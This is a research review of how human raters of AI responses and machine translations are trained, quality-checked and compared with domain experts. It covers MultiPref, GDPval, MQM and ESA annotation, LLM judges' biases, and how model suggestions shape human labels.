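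Raters then label practice items and get feedback on each mistake. In the earlier pasta example, useful feedback for a rater who chose the longer response would point out the wrong boiling point and show where to look up the correct one. Telling them to "choose the more accurate response" wouldn't help if they thought they had already done so. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) recommends making practice items deliberately tricky by including verbose, copied or oversimplified summaries.

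Raters then take a qualifying test on new items. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that raters should get at least ten practice ratings within one point of the experts' scores on a six-point scale. They did not test this rule, and it looks lenient because someone who gave every summary a 3 would be within one point on every summary that experts had scored 2, 3 or 4.

Short tests are also unreliable. If raters must choose correctly in at least 8 of 10 pairs, someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of passing, but someone who is right 75% of the time fails almost half the time. If they must get at least 28 of 40 right, fewer than 1% of guessers pass and only about 18% of the 75%-accurate raters fail. The longer test takes more paid time for each applicant, which is easier to justify if raters stay for months.

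Once real labeling starts, the developer mixes in hidden check items. These should look like the other items and come from current models, so that raters can't recognize them. The developer also recalibrates raters periodically by repeating the practice and feedback with recent cases they got wrong. This is especially useful after the guidelines change or new models start making different kinds of mistakes.

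### Evidence from other kinds of rating

Psychologists who study job appraisals have tested a similar method, called frame-of-reference training. It gives raters a standard for each quality they will rate, so that they share an idea of what good and poor performance look like. *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024) explains that psychologists proposed it in 1981 as an alternative to rater error training, which warned raters about mistakes such as the halo effect and had produced inconsistent results.

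*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated a 1994 meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt with over four times as many studies of this method, and found that the training makes ratings more accurate.

Rater training may improve accuracy more through practice than through instruction. In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) argue that earlier studies lacked rigorous control groups, which made it too easy to show an improvement. In their own experiment, which tested the parts of training separately, repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. Teaching raters the standards made them agree more with one another but did not add to their accuracy. A developer with a limited budget should therefore probably spend it on practice items with feedback before lengthening the guidelines. Experiments on training should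 also give the untrained group the same amount of practice, since DeepMind's fact-checking raters seem to have improved through practice alone.

Exam boards also train their raters. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, Raczynski (2014) notes that researchers have studied this training far less in large-scale writing tests than in the workplace. The study randomly assigned 66 raters for a statewide writing test to train on their own or in groups. It compared these two training methods and did not measure how much better trained raters are than untrained ones.

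Training doesn't always help. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them assess trainees' suturing and knot tying. The training had no significant effect on how well any of the four assessment tools worked. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest gain, or the surgeons may already have shared a clear idea of good technique, which would leave the training little to add.

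This last possibility matters when a developer hires experts. It is also unclear how well the appraisal results apply to factual errors in AI responses. Frame-of-reference training teaches people how to judge what they have noticed, but crowd workers who label AI responses often don't notice factual errors. Practice items with feedback could teach raters to look up numbers and names, but the appraisal studies don't show that raters would keep doing so once the feedback stopped.

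### Teaching raters the trainers' taste

Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgment. Raters' agreement with the researchers therefore measures how well the raters learned the researchers' preferences, including any based on superficial cues.

In their data, researchers and raters had similar preferences. In pairs of summaries by the same small model, researchers chose the one that copied more from the post 62% of the time, and raters did so 58% of the time. Researchers chose the longer one 55.5% of the time, and raters 54.4%. These preferences don't prove that the researchers were biased, since a summary that copies more is often more accurate. But if they were biased toward length or copying, a check based on their labels couldn't have detected the same bias in raters.

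Discussion among the trainers doesn't solve this. Researchers' agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed comparisons, but Hagendorff and Fabi warn that people in groups tend to conform, so their joint conclusions aren't necessarily better than their separate ones. OpenAI itself says that researchers' labels probably shouldn't be the standard for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, and that people the model will affect should help define good behavior.

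Reference labels must come from an independent source to guard against a shortcut that raters share. If a task has no answer key or tests, the developer can get labels from experts who neither wrote the guidelines nor took part in the training.

The choice of check items matters as much as who labels them. Suppose the longer response is correct in 80% of the check pairs. A rater who always chooses the longer response scores 80% and looks competent, but would score only 50% if the longer response were correct in half the pairs. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the longer response is right and pairs where it is wrong would reveal the habit even more clearly. Some check pairs should never appear in training, so that raters can't pass by remembering them.

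### How many labels to check

Many prompts have no correct answer, and comparing raters with an expert then becomes inefficient. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out why. They assume that a rater judges a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The chance that the rater agrees with an expert is then

$$\frac{1+\bar c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad \bar c = \text{average of } 4\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac12\right).$$

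Here $p$ is the chance that a careful rater prefers the first response, and $p_e$ is the chance that the expert does. If both are 90%, a careful rater agrees with the expert 82% of the time, and one who always flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. If both are 60%, the careful rater agrees only 52% of the time, because careful people often disagree about such pairs. Telling the careful rater from the coin-flipper would then take thousands of checks.

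Liu and colleagues applied their analysis to four collections of preference labels. On three of them, even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 checked labels per rater to separate fully careful raters from somewhat careless ones with reasonable reliability. On the fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner, it needed far fewer. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the developer wants a weekly assessment, experts would have to check several hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that the developer could hire those experts to do the labeling instead.

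Their alternative is to show raters some pairs twice and count how often they give the same answer. This takes no expert time and doesn't penalize people for unusual tastes. In their calculations, it often needed fewer checks than comparison with an expert, especially when most pairs were close. But the calculations assume that careless raters answer at random. A rater who always chooses the longer response would give the same answer both times and seem careful, so the developer would still need some pairs with a known error to catch that rater.

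## Crowd workers and domain experts labeling the same pairs

Checking raters against experts helps only if the experts' labels are better. To test that, researchers need both groups to label the same responses and an independent way to tell who was right. MultiPref, a dataset that Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, has labels from both groups but no reference labels, so it can show how much crowd workers and experts differ but not which group's labels are more accurate.

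### Two crowd workers and two experts per pair

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of responses from six models. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. No rater belonged to both groups, according to *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on training methods that uses the dataset.

MultiPref recruited its raters through Prolific and used their education to decide who counted as an expert, according to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Experts had to have a graduate degree in the relevant field (Kaufmann and colleagues). A degree doesn't guarantee that someone can spot an error in a chatbot's answer, and some prompts have no relevant field, such as a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, or a request for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky."

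*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares the two groups' labels, but not their time or pay. Each group had only two raters, so a group has a clear label only when both agree, and the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs. The main analysis therefore keeps only the 2,885 pairs (27.6%) on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The experts' label differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of these pairs. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them, and one group called a tie on the other 14.4%.

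Across the whole dataset, how often the groups name opposite winners depends heavily on the rule for split votes. If a split counts as a tie, they do so in 2.5% of pairs, which are the same 265 or so pairs as before divided by a larger total. If a split goes to the first response whenever either rater chose it, the figure is 29.8%.

### How much of the difference is chance

Two groups of raters can disagree even if they contain the same kinds of people. Suppose two experts and two crowd workers compare two responses so close that each rater is equally likely to pick either one. The experts agree with each other half the time, and so do the crowd workers. When both groups are unanimous, they pick opposite winners half the time.

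A rough calculation shows how much this could matter in MultiPref. Suppose that on a given pair every rater has the same chance $p_A$ of choosing the first response, $p_B$ of choosing the second and $p_T$ of calling a tie, and that these chances vary from pair to pair. The share of all pairs on which both groups are unanimous but name opposite winners is then

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\left[p_A^2\,p_B^2\right],$$

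where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs. The calculation assumes that the chances follow a Dirichlet distribution, a common model for proportions that vary between items. It sets that distribution to match the experts' rate of agreement (49.9%), the share of ties in the dataset (26%) and the 1.78 votes for the second response for every vote for the first.

| | Jha's result | Expected with no difference between groups |
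|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which both groups were unanimous | 27.6% | 27% |
| Of these, pairs with different labels | 23.6% | 25% |
| Of these, pairs with opposite winners | 9.2% | 11% |

The match depends on the assumptions, including that crowd workers agree with one another as often as experts do, and Jha doesn't report how often crowd workers agree. If raters instead agree perfectly on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the two groups would be expected to give different labels on 18% of pairs and pick opposite winners on 8%. Either way, a developer who hired a single group and split it at random could see most or all of the disagreement that Jha found. Randomly reassigning the four raters on each pair to two groups and recounting would show whether the disagreement between crowd workers and experts exceeds what a random split produces, but the preprint doesn't include this test.

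Jha's other dataset, a set of test conversations called MT-Bench, also suggests that expertise isn't the main cause, because disagreement was about as high without any crowd workers. MT-Bench's creators and recruited experts both judged some of the same items. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups' labels differed 30.5% of the time, and the groups picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

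Replacing the experts' labels with the crowd workers' changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so chance alone would typically change its win rate by only about one point. So the two groups probably favor somewhat different models, but the effect is much smaller than the 23.6% suggests.

### Why the ranking of models didn't change

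Jha ranked the six models by the crowd workers' labels and by the experts' labels and got the same order. Disagreements between the groups mostly cancel out in a ranking. For example, if the experts prefer model X in one comparison with model Y and model Y in another, and the crowd workers choose the opposite each time, both groups' labels give each model one win. Jha also tried five ways of handling split votes. Four gave the same ranking, and the fifth changed the positions of four models.

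The models also happened to be fairly far apart. The gaps between neighbors in the ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Two neighbors trade places if the change of raters helps the lower one by more than the gap between them. Jha estimates that the difference between two models' changes has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The chance of a swap across a gap of $g$ points is then

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{2.6}\right),$$

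where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the two models 0.8 points apart, this gives 38%.

To estimate the chance of swaps in larger rankings, Jha spread more models evenly over the same range of about 20 points. With ten models, each gap is 2.2 points, and each pair of neighbors has about an 80% chance of keeping its order. If the nine pairs are independent, the chance of at least one swap is 1 − 0.805⁹, or 0.86. With 20 models, it is 0.9997.

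The exact figures deserve some caution. Jha trusts the method because its 28.1% for six models is close to the 28.2% from resampling the actual pairs, but the method's figure assumes the models are evenly spaced. With the actual gaps, the same formula gives about 62%, so the match looks like a coincidence. The general conclusion is still sound, because fitting more models into the same range makes the gaps smaller. A public leaderboard with a hundred models could easily change if its operator hired different raters.

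### LLM judges matched the crowd more often

Jha also asked three LLM judges to label 2,500 of the pairs, showing them each pair in both orders. These are the results for pairs on which a judge gave the same answer in both orders:

| Judge | Matched experts | Matched crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

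All three judges agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the domain experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. In Jha's planned main analysis, which included all pairs, the gaps were smaller, at 2.2 to 4.3 points, and two of the three confidence intervals touched zero.

The judges may agree with the crowd more often than with the experts because the judges and the crowd share bad habits, such as rewarding length, that the experts avoid. But the crowd could instead have been right more often, or the experts' labels could have been noisier. Jha initially attributed the gap to noise in the labels, but withdrew this explanation because it would mean the most consistent judge should have the largest gap, and that judge had the smallest. Three judges are too few to rule out noise. Jha also suggests that developers may have trained the judges on crowd workers' preferences, but couldn't test this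 without knowing what data they used.

Developers often cite an LLM judge's agreement with human raters as evidence that the judge works. Jha's results suggest that they should also say who the raters were. The order of the responses and the output format mattered even more. Reversing the order changed the judges' preferred response on 24% to 45% of pairs. When Jha changed only the required output format, one judge agreed with its earlier answers on 47.2% of 500 pairs.

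### Which cues each group followed

The published figures on surface cues in MultiPref combine crowd workers and experts. *BA-DPO* reports that one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other in 58.7% of the judgments that named a winner, and that the longer response won 73% of those. This doesn't show whether raters preferred the longer responses for their length or their content. The dataset records which group each rater belonged to, so anyone could calculate the figures separately for each group.

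Zhang and colleagues found serious disagreement among MultiPref's raters on about 39% of pairs, and three of the researchers classified the causes in a sample of 50 of those pairs. A pair could have several causes. The most common was length (38%), followed by formatting, ambiguous prompts and differences between two refusals (20% each). Errors in a response contributed to the disagreement in 14% of pairs. The researchers inferred these causes from the responses, so they may have missed factual errors. Still, if much of the disagreement is about how long or how structured an answer should be, a graduate degree does little to make a rater's judgment more authoritative.

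Disagreement about technical depth contributed to 10% of the sampled cases, and in these cases experts could even be the worse judges. One prompt came from someone who had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted an explanation. A physicist might prefer a more precise answer that that person would find harder to follow.

Wu and Aji's experiment with planted errors is more informative about cues, because they knew which answers were wrong. The table shows how many Elo points each flaw cost, compared with a correct answer of about 100 words, when raters gave a single overall judgment:

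| Flaw | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Half the length | −121 | −133 |
| Grammatical mistakes | −76 | −54 |
| About three minor factual errors | −59 | −138 |
| About three major factual errors | −66 | −270 |

Crowd workers penalized a correct answer for being short almost twice as much as they penalized a full-length answer for major factual errors. Experts penalized the errors more than the shortness. Based on these ratings, a full-length correct answer would beat one with major factual errors about 59% of the time with crowd workers and 83% with experts.

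This is the best evidence for expert labels in these studies, but it is limited. The experts made only 200 comparisons, so their ratings are imprecise. They were also not specialists, and the answers were about general knowledge, so their advantage may have come from care rather than expertise. They spent about two minutes comparing each pair of short answers, while crowd workers could submit after 20 seconds. Experts also favored the longer answer when Wu and Aji asked which was more helpful, scoring the short correct answer 229 points below the long one, compared with only 62 points for crowd workers.

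### Professionals comparing work from their own field

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, goes much further in matching raters to the material. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and real estate. The task writers averaged 14 years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Other professionals from the relevant occupations graded the results on 220 of the tasks. They saw the request and any reference files, ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work, such as reports or slide decks, and explained their choices in writing. One of the pieces was by a human professional.

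Grading a comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes the first time a grader worked on a given task. Patwardhan and colleagues value that time at $86, using median wages for each occupation, and say this probably understates what such experienced people charge. By contrast, the lawyers who compared legal documents for JudgmentBench typically took about two minutes per pair.

Even with this much time, the graders often disagreed. Each gave the model's work a score $H$ of 1 if it was better than the human's, 0 if it was worse and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders was the average of

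$$1-|H_1-H_2|,$$

so a tie and a win count as half agreement. The result was 70.8%. Patwardhan and colleagues avoided kappa because the scores are ordered, though weighted kappa exists for exactly this kind of score. Chance agreement on their measure can't be lower than 50%, so a weighted kappa based on it would be at most about 0.42. In a separate check, other professionals reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost to a human, and about 23% of their ratings said GPT-5's work was actually better.

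Style clearly influenced the grades. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first among the models tested in 2025 and did especially well on formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy and following instructions, and lost mainly because of formatting errors. Its win rate rose by 5 points when Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its files for visual problems, but the same prompt also told it to check for correctness and avoid wordiness, so not all of that gain came from formatting. The blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

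The graders may have been right to consider style and appearance. Patwardhan and colleagues treat both as legitimate parts of the work, and a client would object to a slide with text running off the edge. But each comparison produced one overall verdict, so a developer can't tell from the win rates how heavily graders weighed layout against accuracy. GDPval also can't show what the professionals' expertise added, because no crowd workers judged the same work.

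### Errors that only a specialist can see

Expertise probably matters most when a response has an error that nobody could find by looking something up. A crowd worker with a search engine and enough time can find the wrong boiling point in the earlier pasta example, and a physicist who skims the response will miss it. For errors like this, giving ordinary raters sources and time is probably a better use of money than hiring physicists.

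Omissions are harder to catch by searching than false claims. Suppose an assistant reviews a shop lease and describes every clause correctly, but doesn't mention that the lease puts no limit on the annual service charge. A property lawyer would notice because such leases often include a limit, while a careful crowd worker would have no false claim to look up. Judging which of ten accurate warnings matters most to the tenant also takes experience that a search doesn't easily replace. But the lawyer would still have to read the whole review, so paying for expertise without paying for that time could waste much of the money.

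A developer can test whether experts are worth the cost before hiring them for a whole project. One specialist could remove an important point from each of several good responses and fill the space with something true but unimportant, so that raters can't identify the original by its length. A second specialist would confirm that the missing point matters. Crowd workers and experts would then compare the original and altered versions, with the same time for each pair. If both groups choose the original equally often, the developer can use crowd workers for that kind of material. If only the experts tend to choose the original, the developer could send them just the prompts where such omissions are likely.

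MultiPref could provide some of the missing evidence. People with time and sources could check the roughly 265 pairs where the two groups picked opposite winners, without knowing which group chose which response. Many of these pairs may be matters of taste. Where one response contains a clear error, the checkers could count how often each group chose the other response.

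## Professional translators marking errors

Researchers evaluating machine translation had trouble with fluent but faulty text years before chatbots became common. Their experiments show more clearly than the chatbot studies what changes when professionals replace crowd workers and when raters mark errors instead of giving one score.

### A claim of human parity

Hassan, Aue and colleagues claimed in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) that their system had matched professional translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for human and machine translations. Inconsistent raters make parity easier to reach under this definition, because noise in the scores hides real differences. The raters were bilingual crowd workers who saw sentences without the surrounding article.

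Raters can't detect some translation errors from a single sentence. Finnish, for example, uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so raters can't tell that "He resigned on Monday" is a mistranslation unless they have read in an earlier paragraph that the minister is a woman. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had raters compare human and machine translations as isolated sentences and as whole documents. The raters preferred the human translations more strongly when they saw whole documents.

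*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), by Toral, Castilho and colleagues, found another weakness, that part of the Chinese test material had originally been written in another language. On the part originally written in Chinese, human translations were significantly better than the machine's, though only five people rated them. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), several researchers from both critiques then traced the parity result to the design of the evaluation.

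### Scoring one sentence by its errors

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators record each error. They adapted Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme from two EU research projects.

Raters see a document next to its translation and work through it in segments of one or more sentences. They highlight each error and choose a category, such as mistranslation, omission, grammar or awkward style. They then grade it as major if it could mislead the reader, minor if it is noticeable but harmless, or neutral if it is only a matter of taste. They mark up to five errors per segment, or label the whole segment a "non-translation" if it is too garbled to analyze. The penalty is

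$$25N + 5M + m + 0.1\,p,$$

where $N$ is 1 for a non-translation and 0 otherwise, $M$ is the number of major errors, $p$ is the number of minor punctuation errors and $m$ is the number of other minor errors.

In an invented example, the German sentence "Die Brücke bleibt bis Ende Juli gesperrt" means that the bridge will stay closed until the end of July. A system translates it as "The bridge will remain closed until end of June ." A careful rater marks "June" as a major mistranslation (5 points), the missing "the" as a minor grammatical error (1) and the stray space as a minor punctuation error (0.1), for a total of 6.1. If a second rater marks only "June" (5) and a third marks only the missing "the" (1), the segment's penalty is the average of the three totals, about 4.0. A clumsy translation with the right month might get only 1 point, although someone who read only the English would probably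 prefer the one with the wrong month.

The weights are partly a matter of choice. Freitag and colleagues tried several sets and looked for one whose ranking of systems stayed stable when they redrew the test segments at random and matched the ranking from professionals' overall scores. With the weights they chose, 39% of the redrawn English-to-German tests and 28% of the Chinese-to-English ones produced exactly the same ranking as the full test.

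### How each group ranked the human translations

Freitag and colleagues used texts from the 2020 competition at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. The texts included 1,418 segments for translation from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. For each language pair, they compared ten sets of translations. People produced three of the German sets and two of the English ones, and machine translation systems produced the rest.

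The table shows where the human translations ranked under four protocols:

| Raters and task | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's original raters, score from 0 to 100 | 1st, 4th, 10th | 9th of 9 |
| Crowd workers, score from 0 to 6 | 1st, 2nd, 5th | 2nd, 7th |
| Professionals, score from 0 to 6 | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd |
| Professionals, marked errors | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd |

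WMT's original raters were researchers and translators for German and crowd workers for Chinese. The crowd workers compared each translation with a human reference translation instead of the Chinese text, so only one of the two human translations got a score.

The German translation that WMT's raters placed last was an existing translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could while keeping its meaning. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favor literal translations because those are easier to check, while professionals can see that a freer version is also correct. If so, literal wording is a superficial cue for crowd workers, much as length is for people rating AI responses.

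Crowd workers also barely distinguished good translations from bad ones. Their average scores for the ten German sets ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. Human translations also received clearly lower penalties for marked errors than machine translations did. The human German translations averaged 0.75 to 1.41 penalty points per segment, while the best machine averaged 2.02.

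### Expertise, context and error marking

The design separates the effect of expertise from that of error marking fairly well. Crowd workers and professionals used the same 0-to-6 scale, and both could see the whole document, so the human translations rose to the top mostly because professionals rated them. Marking errors didn't change where the human translations ranked, and the machine rankings were also similar, though Freitag and colleagues had chosen the error weights partly to produce that match.

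Professionals who marked errors agreed with each other more than those who gave overall scores. Pairwise agreement was 0.584 versus 0.304 for German and 0.412 versus 0.169 for Chinese. To make the two methods comparable, Freitag and colleagues sorted the penalties into seven groups. A segment with one minor error fell into the same group as one with a single major error, which may have made agreement look better than it was. Different people also did the two tasks, six professionals on each for every language pair.

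Freitag and colleagues argue that error marking separates similar systems better than overall scores do. They cite two Chinese-to-English systems that were 0.04 points apart on professionals' overall scores and, according to their results table, 0.29 apart on error penalties. However, the two scales have different ranges. As a share of the range across the eight machine systems, the gap is 29% for overall scores and 35% for penalties, so the advantage in this case is small.

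Raters had document context under all four protocols, so the study can't show what it contributed. Läubli and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on the effect of context. Nobody asked crowd workers to mark errors, so the study also doesn't show whether MQM would help people without professional skills. Crowd workers' poor results with yes-or-no error questions suggest that it might not help much.

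The professionals' overall scores cost about the same as the crowd workers', while MQM cost three times as much as either. For someone who only needs to rank translation systems, having professionals give one overall score looks like the best value. Freitag and colleagues also estimated that MQM would need many ratings to rank systems reliably, 951 per system for German and 3,720 for Chinese.

### Marking errors without sorting them

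*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a cheaper protocol, ESA. Raters highlight errors and grade them as major or minor but don't assign categories. They then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible.

Kocmi and colleagues use this score instead of summing penalties because a sum can misrepresent quality. Repeating a text and its translation doubles the penalty, although the quality is the same. A sum can also count a single mistake twice. In one of their examples, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data. The rater marked both the verb and its auxiliary, which was wrong for the same reason, and gave the sentence 70%.

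The study tested ESA on 12 machine translation systems and one human translation from English to German. Ten experienced MQM raters marked errors with MQM, while eight bilingual speakers and, in a separate run, ten translators used ESA. Averaged across raters, the median time per segment was 34 seconds with ESA and 49 seconds with MQM. With all judgments pooled, the medians were 29 and 38 seconds. The MQM experts were paid twice as much per hour, so by these times, rating a segment with ESA cost 35% to 38% as much as with MQM.

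Both ESA and the new MQM run put 74 of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as the reference, an earlier set of high-quality MQM ratings. Single scores without marked errors did noticeably worse.

The figures for agreement are harder to interpret:

| Correlation between scores for the same segments | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Different raters, Pearson | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Different raters, Kendall | 0.254 | 0.116 |
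| Same raters two months later, Pearson | 0.403 | 0.189 |
| Same raters two months later, Kendall | 0.149 | 0.207 |

The comparison between different raters favors ESA because both ESA groups used the same software, while Kocmi and colleagues compared their MQM raters with earlier MQM raters who had used different software and marked about six times as many errors per segment. They also say that ESA scored higher on every measure, but the last row of their results contradicts this.

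Attention checks measure more directly whether raters notice errors. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." MQM raters marked 76% of these errors and ESA raters 56%. But ESA raters scored the damaged version below the original more often (86% of the time, against 78% for MQM raters), so some of them apparently noticed the nonsense without highlighting it. The missing highlights matter little when ranking translation systems, but they are a problem for a developer who wants a list of errors.

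Even professionals miss many errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) had highly skilled translators mark errors in translations that WMT had already evaluated with ESA. They found 90% of the errors that WMT's raters had marked, while WMT's raters had found only 21% of the errors that the skilled translators marked. Some of the extra marks may be matters of taste, but the difference is large.

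### The 2025 and 2026 evaluations

WMT adopted ESA in 2024, when professional translators annotated nearly 50,000 outputs, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 competition, which covered 60 systems. Professional raters used ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two. They judged texts as whole documents, and the organizers used software to pick harder passages in news, speech and social media.

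When professionals rated whole documents, human translations no longer clearly came out ahead. They were in the top group, within which statistical tests couldn't separate the translations, for only 6 of 15 language pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, winning in 14. *REBEAL* (2026) argues that human reference translations are no longer the best available. That may well be true for many texts, although raters who miss most errors could also be overrating fluent machine output. The human references probably also varied in quality.

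Automatic scoring was a poor substitute for the raters. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic metrics in all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human raters. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that in a related 2025 competition, error spans from the best automatic raters overlapped with human ones by 9% to 13%, while those from different people overlapped by 47%.

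*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of ESA in which raters see several translations of a document side by side. Professional translators judged ten English-to-Japanese translations, including a human one. Showing three at once cut the average time per segment from 77.8 seconds to 53.7 and reduced the average difference between two raters' scores from 20.0 points to 17.0. A translation's score dropped by only about half a point when a stronger translation was on the same screen.

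But raters marked fewer errors when they saw translations side by side, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that finding a mistake in one translation helps raters find it in others, but these figures don't show this, and some of the time saved may reflect less thorough marking. In a smaller test with one translation at a time, clearer instructions, with detailed descriptions of each score level and a better tutorial, raised the number of marked errors from 2.8 to 3.5 per segment and the time from 151 to 167 seconds.

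The human translation ranked fifth when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three. This could mean that direct comparison makes good human work easier to recognize, but the scores were close and the test had only 97 segments.

WMT appears to have moved in this direction. Its 2026 results paper is titled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale," according to the conference schedule in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. The released data contains 561,481 marked errors on 102,060 items from 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (2026). Raters graded each error as major or minor without assigning it a category, and just under half were major. *In the Blind* found that only about 19% of the translated segments it examined had more than one set of marks, so most scores depend on a single rater. Kocmi (2026) told participants on the conference mailing list that raters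 would see the same instructions as the translation systems, so that they could also judge whether a system followed them.

### From translations to AI responses

Raters of AI responses should see the whole conversation and any attached files, just as translators need the whole document. Severity levels are also useful here because the developer has to decide in advance how much an error counts. In the earlier pasta example, raters would only have to decide whether the wrong boiling point was a major or a minor error.

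Errors are much easier to check in translation, because everything in a translation should correspond to something in the source. A rater who doubts a date can check it against the source sentence, but most AI responses have no such source. Marking errors therefore works best for summaries and for answers about a supplied document. Qualified raters are also easier to find for translation. Freitag and colleagues' MQM study used six professionals per language pair for all its ratings, whereas rating the responses to a day's chatbot requests might take a lawyer, a nurse and a programmer.

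Raters can also use the source text to find content the translator left out, which ESA has them mark with a "missing" tag. But a response to an open question has no fixed list of things it should include. Extra information, normally an error in a translation, may be the most useful part of an AI response.

Differences in length are another problem. The source text largely fixes how long a translation should be, but one AI response can be several times as long as another response to the same prompt. A 400-word answer with one minor error per 100 words gets four penalty points, and a 100-word answer with the same error rate gets one, even if the longer answer is much more useful. Dividing the penalty by length would reward padding, because harmless filler would lower the penalty per word.

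Adding up errors also ignores everything a response does well. A refusal like "I can't help with that" contains no errors, so it would get a perfect MQM score. ESA handles this better, because a rater can mark no errors and still give the refusal a low score.

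## When agreement between raters rises and accuracy does not

Professional translators gave more similar scores when they saw several translations side by side, but they also marked fewer errors. Results like this are hard to interpret because agreement can rise either when raters all get better at the task or when they all take the same shortcut.

### Agreement under two invented protocols

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of responses, and exactly one response in each pair is correct. The longer response is correct in 60 of the pairs. The software shuffles the responses, so the longer one and the correct one each appear on the left half the time.

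Under protocol A, raters check nothing and always pick the longer response. Under protocol B, every rater checks the claims and picks the correct response 80% of the time. These raters' mistakes on any given pair are independent of one another.

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 100% | 68% |
| Kappa | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy of one rater | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 60% | 89.6% |

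Protocol A's raters give identical labels, so they agree on every pair and are right on 60. Each rater picks the left response half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (1 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 1. (With "longer" and "shorter" as the labels, kappa would be undefined.)

Two of protocol B's raters agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they agree 68% of the time. Chance agreement is again 0.50, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.36. A majority of three is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), for a total of 89.6%. A majority of five is right 94.2% of the time. Under protocol A, a majority of any size is right 60% of the time, because extra raters repeat the same mistakes.

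A developer who accepted only protocols with a kappa above 0.8 would keep A and reject B.

### Raters who saw a language model's suggestions

Raters can also make the same mistake because they all saw the same suggestion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a language model's suggestions change people's labels. Their 410 raters, recruited on Prolific, chose themes from a fixed list to tag excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccines, with 20 tags to choose from, such as "family and friends" and "mistrust or skepticism". Five people tagged each excerpt, and each person worked under only one condition.

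A control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's tags in a line of text below the excerpt, and a third saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI. The software highlighted GPT-4's tags in advance on the fourth group's answer form. Raters in every group could choose other tags or none.

Schroeder and colleagues then calculated what share of GPT-4's tags the raters had also applied, depending on how many of the five had to agree:

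| Raters who applied the tag | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

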